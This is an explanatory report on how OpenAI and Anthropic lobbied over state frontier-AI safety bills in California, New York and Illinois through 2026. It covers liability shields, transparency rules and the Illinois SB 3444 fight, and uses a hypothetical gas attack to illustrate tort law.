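# OpenAI, Anthropic and State AI Legislation in 2026

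## State AI safety laws and the two companies before 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are artificial intelligence (AI) companies based in San Francisco. Both build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and sell access to them through ChatGPT and Claude respectively. Since 2024 both have tried to influence state laws on the risk that such models contribute to mass death or destruction. In the spring of 2026 they took opposite sides on an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. Within weeks both were backing a stricter Illinois bill, SB 315, which became law in July. Each company already had a record on three earlier bills, two in California and one in New York.

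OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2021 a group of its former staff founded Anthropic because they wanted a company that gave more weight to safety research. The founders included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, who became Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director. Both companies have supported AI regulation, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked for it many times. The companies have differed mostly over which government should write the rules and what should happen to a company whose model helps cause a disaster.

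### Why the states legislate

By the end of 2025 Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, and state legislators had taken up the issue instead. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) counted 1,071 AI bills across the 50 states in that year's sessions, many of them on narrower matters such as sexual deepfakes. California matters more than most states because so much of the industry is there. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists the state as home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. A company that left California would still be subject to the state's rules if it kept selling to Californians.

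OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on whether the federal government should override state AI laws. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government that would also exempt the companies from state AI laws. Republicans in Congress then proposed to block state regulation of AI for ten years. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, opposed the proposal in *The New York Times*. *Anthropic CEO Says Proposed 10-year Ban on State AI Regulation* (LeadingAge Ohio, 2025) quotes him calling a moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and proposing a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

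### The legal terms

Suppose a developer releases a model, and a few people with no training in chemistry use its step-by-step help to make poison gas. They release it in a railway station, killing 120 people. The killers have no money, so the victims' families seek compensation from the developer.

Under ordinary American tort law, which covers civil wrongs, the families would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer did not take the care a reasonable company would have taken and that this contributed to the deaths. They might show, for example, that its competitors test every model for help with chemical weapons and that this developer skipped the test. Recklessness is harder to prove. The families would need evidence that the developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, such as a message showing that an employee warned that the model could guide a beginner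 to a working weapon and a manager released it regardless. Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove negligence or recklessness, because the developer would have to pay however careful it had been. American courts apply that rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

A safe harbor, or liability shield, might exempt a developer from liability if it published a safety plan and did not act recklessly. The skipped test would then not help the families, because it proves only negligence, not recklessness.

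Suppose the state also requires developers to publish their test results, and this one published none. The families can sue over that breach only if the statute gives them a private right of action. Otherwise, enforcement is up to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can seek a penalty paid to the state. The families still have their negligence claim, which does not depend on the statute. But Congress could pass a law that preempts, or displaces, both the state's publication rule and tort claims, or only the publication rule. States can preempt their own cities' rules in the same way.

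### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, the first of the three bills, in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized its provisions in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed it. SB 1047 covered models trained with roughly 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety framework (which the bill called a "safety and security protocol") and the means to shut the whole system down. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required independent audits. The attorney general could have sought damages, court orders, and penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

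The July 2024 version of the bill would also have let the state sue over an inadequate safety framework before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic (2024) objected mainly to this. In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Hank Dempsey, the company's state policy lead, wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. He argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so a state agency writing standards might get them wrong. Anthropic's own framework, the first in the industry, was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when applying it to a single product launch.

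Dempsey proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, but the state would not dictate its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a developer that failed to publish or implement its framework, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the framework's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. In the gas attack, a developer would have broken no rule by leaving chemical weapons out of its framework, but a court would count the omission against it after the deaths.

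Dempsey argued that AI developers have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse of their models and to take reasonable measures against it, because they can in principle train a model to refuse. By contrast, he said, no court blames a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. This is a good argument for some duty of care, but it leaves open how much weight a court should give a refusal that works "in principle" when a determined user gets around it.

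Although Anthropic wanted developers to face greater liability after a disaster, many of the letter's other proposals would have reduced developers' obligations and the state's power to act before one. Anthropic asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, narrower whistleblower protections that excluded contractors, and the removal of a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

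The legislature accepted many of the changes and rejected many others. Anthropic's second letter (Anthropic 2024), which Amodei sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, fell slightly short of an endorsement, though it is often remembered as one. Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. He also listed his remaining concerns, including the attorney general's remaining power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. He then set out what any law on frontier models would need. He put transparency first but doubted that it would be enough alone, since companies could publish very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. He thought they also needed "harder incentives", such as liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance. He agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed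 to handle such risks, but he did not expect Congress to act in time.

OpenAI took the opposite position in a letter to Wiener on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of safe development but opposed the bill because he thought the federal government should handle the questions of national security and competitiveness that frontier models raise. OpenAI (2024) pointed out that federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and warned that states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. Kwon also predicted that engineers and companies would leave California. He thought states could usefully legislate on bias in hiring, deepfakes, data centers and power plants.

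*Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that Wiener called the warning about departures a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to anyone offering services to Californians. Kwon's point about expertise was stronger, but it depended on the federal government using its expertise. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI and the new federal AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by March mass firings had gutted the institute. Kwon's letter contains no argument about liability. OpenAI's public case in 2024 was about who should regulate, and it did not address who should pay.

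Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, as OpenAI wanted, but not for OpenAI's reasons. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also disagreed with Kwon about leaving regulation to Washington, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He then commissioned a group of academics to recommend a better approach.

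### SB 53 and the end of the liability provisions

The group's June 2025 report emphasized transparency, and in July Wiener rewrote SB 53, a smaller whistleblower bill, around its recommendations. He had dropped the part of SB 1047 that made developers liable for harm, and MultiState noted that he closed one announcement with the words "No liability."

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom the following month. His letter does not mention SB 53 by name, but its proposal would have greatly weakened any such law. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal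 agency. OpenAI would have qualified under both conditions. It had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it had committed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal successor to the AI Safety Institute, evaluate its models for capabilities that bear on national security.

The proposal is sensible in part, because a federal agency can run tests that require classified knowledge, and a developer gains little from filing the same report three times. In a post accompanying the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that a patchwork of state rules could slow American companies while their Chinese competitors ignored them. But the proposal required only that a company sign the federal agreement. Lehane did not ask that the agreement be as strict as California's law, or that California be able to check whether the company kept to it.

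Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8. The company still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but Anthropic (2025) argued that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It supported the bill because it would make voluntary practices mandatory, so developers could not quietly drop them under competitive pressure. It also praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

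Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, and later state bills borrow heavily from it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

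Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have the heaviest duties. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. Smaller frontier developers publish a much shorter report. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. None may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

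A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue, but the law gives no one else that right. It preempts local rules on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025.

In the gas attack example, if the developer had promised chemical-weapons tests in its framework and skipped them, the state could collect up to $1 million for that violation, a small sum for a company of this size. If the framework had promised only a weak test and the developer had run it, there might be no violation. Either way, the families could still rely on the ordinary law of negligence, as before. SB 53 dropped the new liability that SB 1047 would have created, but it expressly leaves existing rights and remedies intact.

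Amendments in early September removed the bill's independent audits, which were to begin in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Nolan (2025) reports in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the penalties were weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act.

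Anthropic got much of what it had asked for in July 2024: the 15 days, the exclusion of contractors, and a framework whose contents the company chooses. It did not get the liability that Dempsey had described as the core of his proposal. When Anthropic listed what it wanted added to SB 53 in future, it named a better threshold than computing power, more detail about tests, and a power for regulators to update the rules, but not liability or audits. Yet the law lets a company choose weak safety practices so long as it publishes and follows them, which is close to what Amodei had warned Newsom about a year earlier. A company may reasonably back part of what it wants when the rest cannot pass. Still, before 2026 Anthropic was steady in supporting transparency and less steady in calling for liability.

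Press accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. Government Technology placed the company among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, while Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* cited a Politico report that it had not publicly opposed the bill. The Assembly's register of supporters and opponents from September 2025 does not list OpenAI on either side. OpenAI seems to have sought a way around the law without formally opposing it. It got a narrow version of its request, since California may accept federal rules in place of its own only for incident reporting, and only if they are at least substantially equivalent. The law does not accept the European code as a substitute. OpenAI was nonetheless "pleased" after the signing, Nolan reported, and described the law as a path toward harmonization with the federal government.

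### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Only the attorney general could seek them, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

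Anthropic was less supportive of this bill than it would later be of California's. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that Clark found some key definitions too broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies". He also thought the 72-hour deadline was very short, as Anthropic had complained about SB 1047. The concern about smaller companies is the weakest of the three objections, because the bill covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on training.

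Governor Kathy Hochul shared some of the industry's doubts. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she proposed replacing the bill's text with California's wording, and that legislators negotiated a few stronger provisions back in. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, the same month as a White House executive order against state AI laws. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), she signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend the act in January to bring it closer to SB 53.

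Both companies supported the result. Clark's objections had been to the June text, so Anthropic was not reversing its position. OpenAI's position had changed more. In 2024 Kwon had wanted states to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government. Lehane still preferred a single national standard, but IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* now quoted him calling the pairing of New York with California "a big step in the right direction".

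## What Illinois SB 3444 proposed and how the companies split over it

Less than seven weeks after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate. The bill shared much of its vocabulary with the California and New York laws but had a different purpose. Those laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, while SB 3444 would have made publication optional and protected developers that published one from negligence suits over a catastrophe. The full text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, is six pages long, and some of its largest effects depend on single phrases.

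### The definitions

Section 5 defined a developer as any person or organization that had trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or had a compute cost above $100 million, whereas SB 1047 had required both. SB 3444 set no minimum revenue. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports an estimate by Wired that the bill would cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The shield would therefore have protected Anthropic on the same terms as OpenAI. It would not have protected the many companies that build products on someone else's model, because they have not trained a frontier model.

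PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports an objection from Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property attorney. She said the bill defined an AI model as a mere "component" of a system, which might include parts that are not AI. The problem seems small, since a component would also have had to pass one of the two size tests to count.

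The bill's central term, "critical harm", meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially helped cause. The original RAISE Act used the same figures, but under the Illinois bill a developer would stop being liable for carelessness once the harm reached them.

The harm also had to come about in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or the model itself, without meaningful human involvement, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Many disasters fit neither description. The bill would not have shielded the developer if a model helped someone build a fertilizer bomb that killed 200 people, or helped a hacker who directed every step of a deadly attack on a hospital network. Tolomia's account is imprecise because it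 lists a bad actor's development of a CBRN weapon as a critical harm in itself. Under the bill's text, a nerve agent that killed ten people and did little damage was not a critical harm.

### The shield and its conditions

Section 10(a) would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish and follow a safety and security protocol before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release.

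Most accounts of the bill left out the requirement that a developer follow its protocol. The official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) omits it, as do Tolomia and PPC Land, which say a developer only had to publish its documents. The omission makes the bill look weaker than it was. A developer that promised to test whether its model could help with chemical weapons and then skipped the test would have lost the protection of Section 10(a), and victims could have sued it for negligence as before.

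But the requirement covered only what the developer did before release. A protocol had to describe how the developer would watch for and respond to critical harm once its model was in use. A company could have promised to review suspicious conversations every day, dismissed the reviewers a month after release, and kept its protection as long as no court found the dismissal reckless.

Section 15 required a protocol to cover much the same topics as a framework under SB 53. It had to include the thresholds at which the developer would treat a model as dangerous and how it would decide when a model needed a new assessment, but a "high-level summary" of each topic was enough. The developer had to state "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could have complied by saying it would use none. No provision set a minimum standard for any test or safeguard, so a developer could promise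 little and easily keep its promise. SB 53 has the same weakness, but victims in California can still bring negligence claims when a developer's commitments are weak.

The transparency report was shorter and had to name the model, summarize the assessment results and describe the steps the developer had taken against any risks it found. Developers could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and "proprietary information", which could cover a great deal. They did not have to explain the redactions or give the state a complete copy. Families who suspected that a developer had not followed its protocol might have needed a court order to read the full protocol.

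The bill waived the conditions, including the need for new documents, if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, between the new model and a frontier model it had already evaluated in a similar way. PPC Land noted that this would help companies that release incremental updates. The waiver also removed the duty to follow the protocol, because the same paragraph contained the duties to publish and follow it. But a developer that had seen its new model do far better at chemistry could hardly have claimed to foresee no material difference. And because the comparison had to be with a model the developer had evaluated, it could not have made ten small updates without evaluating them and then compared the tenth only with the ninth.

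None of these steps was compulsory, and a developer that ignored them would only have gone without the shield. The public safety plan is more accurately called a condition of the shield, although Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, writes that the bill required the plan but had no measure for enforcing it. The only sanction for a bad plan was losing the shield, which would have mattered only after a catastrophe.

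### Compliance by agreement

Section 10(b) offered an easier way to qualify. A developer that had produced a protocol broadly like the one in the bill could comply with Section 10(a) in either of two ways. It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which is the basis of the European code of practice. Or it could agree to give a US federal agency access to its models for research, help the agency evaluate them for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market.

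This is very close to what Lehane had asked of California in August 2025, but with a liability shield attached.

Section 10(b) required a developer to agree to be bound by the European requirements, but its protection did not expressly depend on whether it then followed them. Its model also did not have to do well in a federal evaluation. If the agency found that the model could help a beginner make nerve gas, the agreement would still have counted, although a court might well call it reckless to release the model after such a finding. The requirement to follow the protocol would therefore have mattered less in practice than Section 10(a) suggests. A developer could have lost its protection by skipping a test it had promised, then regained it through an agreement signed years earlier.

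A developer that relied on a federal agreement had to certify it to the attorney general. A materially false or misleading certification would have violated the Act, but the bill set no penalty for this. A developer that relied on the European requirements did not have to file anything.

Section 25(b) also accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. If a court had found California's SB 53 substantially similar, a developer could have gained immunity in Illinois by obeying a law that expressly preserves victims' claims. This route was stricter than Section 10(b) in one respect, because the developer had to actually comply with the other state's rules.

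Finally, under Section 25(a), the whole Act, including the shield, would have ceased to apply if the federal government adopted a law or regulations with overlapping requirements for frontier developers. A modest federal reporting rule might have revived negligence claims in Illinois, unless Congress blocked those claims itself. The bill did not define "overlapping" or specify whether the shield would apply if a person died before the federal rule took effect and their family sued afterwards.

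### Ninety-nine deaths or a hundred

In another version of the railway station gas attack, fewer people die. The developer's protocol requires one short questionnaire about chemical weapons, while its competitors spend weeks on tests with professional chemists. The developer runs the questionnaire, publishes its documents and releases the model, and a few untrained people use it to make the gas. The developer was careless but not reckless, because nobody at the company knew how much help the model could give.

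Suppose the gas kills 99 people, seriously injures nobody else and does little damage to property. That is one person short of a critical harm, so the shield does not apply and all 99 families can sue for negligence. They could still lose, because they would have to persuade a court that better testing would probably have prevented the deaths. If they won and the court awarded $5 million for each death, a figure chosen only for illustration, the developer would owe $495 million.

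If the gas kills one more person, the harm becomes critical. The developer has met every condition, so it then owes nothing to any of the 100 families, including the 99 that had claims before the last death.

The result is the same if the hundredth victim survives with a serious injury. The bill did not define "serious injury", so the whole $495 million could depend on how severe one survivor's lung damage was, and the developer's lawyers would have to argue that it was very severe.

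The developer's conduct affects the outcome at 100 deaths but not at 99:

| What the developer did | 99 deaths | 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ran weak tests, as its protocol promised | Families can sue | Shield applies |
| Carelessly skipped a promised test, with no European or federal agreement | Families can sue | Families can sue |
| Carelessly skipped a promised test, but had such an agreement | Families can sue | Shield applies |
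| Knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway, with no agreement | Families can sue | Families can sue |
| Knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway, but had an agreement | Families can sue | Depends on the reading of Section 10(b) |

The words "complied with subsection (a)" make it unclear whether an agreement would protect a reckless developer. Subsection (a) contains both the publication conditions and the exception for intentional and reckless harm, so Section 10(b), read literally, would let a signed agreement satisfy all of it and protect even a reckless developer. A court would probably reject this reading. A company can comply with a duty to publish, but "complied" is an odd word for meeting a condition about one's state of mind, and a legislature would be unlikely to write an exception for recklessness that any developer could cancel by signing an agreement.

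Courts would also have had to decide what it meant to be liable "for critical harms". If the phrase covered every loss from the event, the shield would bar all negligence claims against the developer. If it covered only the losses named in the definition, people with lesser losses could sue for negligence while the families of the dead could not. A commuter who spent one night in hospital would have no serious injury, and a station owner with a $20 million cleaning bill would be far below the $1 billion damage threshold. The families might reply that each of them is claiming for a single death, which is not a critical harm either. That argument would save their claims, but it would leave the shield with almost no effect, and courts usually avoid reading a statute that way.

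The bill did not define "liable", which PPC Land took to mean civil liability. If the word covered only compensation for victims, the attorney general could still have sought penalties under another statute, for example if the developer had deceived its customers about its testing. But the text did not limit the word to compensation, so a developer could have argued that the shield covered penalties too. Either way, the shield protected only developers, so the families could still have sued any company that had carelessly built the model into a product the attackers used.

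### Harm outside Illinois

The bill did not specify where the attack, the developer or the lawsuit had to be. Illinois courts generally presume that a state statute applies only within the state unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise. When a dispute involves several states, a court must first choose which state's law applies. For deaths and injuries, it often chooses the law of the state where they happened or the state with the closest connection to the case.

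The shield would apply if the gas attack happened in Chicago and the families sued there. If the attack happened in Indianapolis and the families sued in Indiana, the judge would have little reason to apply an Illinois statute, and the developer would face an ordinary negligence claim. The outcome is harder to predict if the Chicago families sued in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because the deaths occurred in Illinois but the careless testing probably took place in California. A court could find reasons to apply either state's law.

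Suppose one group released the gas in both cities on the same morning, killing 60 people in Chicago and 40 in Indianapolis. The definition of critical harm was not limited to people in Illinois, so a court that treated this as one event would count 100 deaths. The Chicago families would lose their negligence claims because of deaths in another state, while the Indianapolis families would probably keep theirs if they sued in Indiana.

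One state's shield would therefore have given a developer only patchy protection from liability for a national catastrophe. It would have been much more useful as a model for other states or Congress. OpenAI told Munis that it hoped state laws would "inform a national framework".

### The April hearings

Cunningham filed the bill on February 4, 2026. The Senate assigned it to the Executive Committee on February 17 and moved it the next day to the subcommittee on AI and social media, which Cunningham chaired. On April 9 and 10 the subcommittee held online hearings to discuss nearly 50 bills about AI, privacy, data centers and related subjects, according to Schweikert's *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*. The Illinois General Assembly's notice for the second day, *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026), lists SB 3444 and SB 3261, the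 bill Anthropic preferred, but schedules no votes.

Cunningham presented SB 3444 on the first day. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, calls the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", while the national reports describe OpenAI only as a supporter. Section 10(b) resembles Lehane's letter, which makes Cutinello's description plausible but does not establish who drafted the text.

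The witnesses on AI disagreed about how much the state should do. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology industry group, warned that Illinois might become a "compliance outlier" and that some companies might stop operating there. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might give real help to novices trying to build biological weapons. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, discussed the suits families had begun to bring over chatbots under ordinary tort law. Schweikert quotes him saying that such suits "absolutely are not enough" as AI becomes more powerful, but provide "an essential basis" for later laws. SB 3444 would have prevented many tort suits over the largest disasters.

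OpenAI sent Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, to testify for the bill. She argued mainly against a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules. Wired reported her testimony and the company's support on April 9. Jamie Radice, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company supported approaches like this one because they focused on "reducing the risk of serious harm" while letting people and businesses use the technology. But the bill did not require any developer to reduce a risk. It could have reduced risk only by giving developers a reason to write and follow good protocols, and California law already required the largest developers to publish and follow similar documents.

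PPC Land described OpenAI's support as a shift from resisting restrictive bills to promoting a permissive one. This description is accurate for liability, which Kwon's 2024 letter against SB 1047 had not discussed, but not for the reliance on European rules and federal testing.

### Anthropic's opposition and the end of the bill

The following week, Wired reported that Anthropic opposed the bill. (PPC Land's timeline dates the opposition to April 9, but Munis's April 17 article dates it to that same week.) Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Munis that a good transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company instead supported SB 3261, which combined public safety plans with incident reports and rules to protect children.

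Fernandez was right that the bill gave developers a lot of protection and required little in return, but "all liability" was an exaggeration. Developers would have stayed liable for any harm below the threshold and, on the likelier reading of Section 10(b), for recklessness. Even so, the company was opposing a legal protection it stood to benefit from.

Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, backed away from its main provision, the liability shield, within a week of presenting the bill to his own subcommittee. On April 14 Politico published an email in which he wrote that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. PPC Land quotes his reason: "Illinois has a long history of holding corporations responsible for negligence."

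In its statements that week, OpenAI did not directly defend the shield. It told Politico that it would work with Illinois and other states toward a consistent safety framework, with penalties for noncompliance similar to those in California and New York. The bill as filed contained no penalties. OpenAI also told Munis that it had worked with legislators on the laws in those two states.

Few people outside the company expected the bill to pass. Legal experts told Munis that it was a poor fit for a state with a record of strict technology laws, and Wisor gave it a slim chance. He said his organization had polled people in Illinois on whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and 90 percent were opposed. The poll warrants some caution because it came from a campaign group and the question, as he described it, omitted the bill's conditions and its exception for recklessness. But opposition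 that strong would probably have held up under fairer wording, and it would have worried a senator voting on the bill.

The Senate extended the bill's April 24 deadline to May 15 and then to May 22. Capitol City Now's *Proposals could bring AI out of 'the wild, wild West'* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, introduced eight other AI bills at a Capitol news conference on May 13, including SB 315, a stricter bill that both companies later supported. When the Trump administration's threats against states that regulate AI came up, he replied, "We're going to do the right thing regardless", according to Capitol News Illinois. OpenAI disavowed the liability shield the same month.

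On May 22, the day of the last deadline, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started in February. The official record lists no amendments or votes.

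## OpenAI's case for one shared standard

Two days before the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments Committee, Lehane called OpenAI's approach to state laws "reverse federalism" in an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Under this approach, states legislate first, whereas OpenAI had long wanted the federal government to set one national rule for frontier models and the states not to interfere.

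OpenAI argues that conflicting state rules take up developers' time and money without making anyone safer. A single federal law would fix that, but Congress has not passed one. In OpenAI's view, large states can solve most of the problem themselves by passing near-identical laws, because a developer that must meet the same rules in California, New York and Illinois will probably follow them everywhere. Congress can then make rules that already work into federal law.

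### What a patchwork costs

Niedermeyer warned the Illinois subcommittee in April that conflicting rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land. Lehane made the argument more fully on July 15 in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). He wrote that regulators would struggle to enforce a patchwork of rules, that consumers would find it confusing, and that developers, especially small ones, would spend money on compliance that they could have spent on safety.

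OpenAI had also argued from history in its August 2025 post on the letter to Newsom, which warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation". CEQA is the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which OpenAI said made housing dramatically harder to build because few people understood its wider effects at the time. The comparison is a reasonable warning about well-meant laws, but it is less useful as an argument against inconsistent rules, since CEQA is a single state law.

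The burden of a patchwork of state laws depends on whether the rules conflict. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. The version of SB 315 that Illinois senators introduced in May gave them 72 hours, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). A developer that reports everything within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Differences in definitions are more burdensome. If three states each define an incident differently, the developer's lawyers have to check every event against three definitions while its engineers are still trying to contain it. The worst case would be two states requiring incompatible safeguards, but none of the laws OpenAI has endorsed comes close to that.

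The argument about small companies is the weakest part of the case. The laws in California, New York and Illinois put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI start-ups called the American Innovators Network, thinks this threshold will not keep sparing small companies from those duties. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, quotes him saying that as AI grows, $500 million "is actually not that much money". He may be right, but a company with that much revenue can afford legal help.

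Lehane's argument about expertise is better. In the July statement he warned against "mission creep", meaning states taking on national security risks or highly technical reviews of models. Federal experts have access to classified systems and can work closely with developers' teams, which no state can easily match. Kwon made the same point against SB 1047 in 2024. The argument supports leaving model testing to the federal government, but it is not a reason for states to avoid rules about publication, incident reports or audits, and Lehane does not claim that it is.

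### From matching laws to a national standard

Lehane told Politico that it would be great to "wave a magic wand" and pass a federal law, but California, New York and Illinois were not waiting for one. He described them as "deep blue states" that would regulate AI whatever OpenAI did, leaving open only "what kind" of regulation they would choose. On that view, a company has reason to stop opposing state laws and start shaping them.

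Congress had made some progress by the summer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* notes that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft bill in the first week of June. Lehane welcomed their work in July but still asked the states to keep aligning on three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, the reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. California had supplied the disclosure rules, New York had shown that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois had added the audits. Lehane accepted that legislators often have to include other provisions to win votes, but he feared that a lack of "discipline" would lead to "policy creep" and the return of the patchwork.

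The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the first two laws have largely identical scope and core requirements. New York's law exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no such territorial limit. A developer that has written its framework for California's law has therefore done most of the work needed to comply with New York's.

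Under both laws, companies choose their own methods and standards and must then keep to them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains. This is part of why the laws are easy to align, since a company can write one document that satisfies both states. OpenAI's "national standard" is a standard in a limited sense, because the laws standardize the duty to have a safety plan and follow it, and two developers with very different plans can both comply.

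Illinois legislators adopted the same aim. The Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI* reports that when Cunningham presented the Senate's package of AI bills in May, he said it would help create a "de facto national standard". Lehane used nearly the same words to Politico a week later. Schweikert reports that industry lobbyists had urged the idea on lawmakers, but legislators also have their own reason to like it, since a state that copies its neighbors is less open to accusations of driving companies away. Moore's sources at the statehouse said that Anthropic, too, would ultimately prefer one federal law.

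After Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, praised the law in a Daily Herald op-ed, *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. She called it "reverse federalism in action" and a playbook that other states, Congress and the White House should follow. She praised its annual audits most, because Illinois would no longer have to take a company's word that it had complied. Lehane wants to go further and make the federal law the basis of an American-led global framework.

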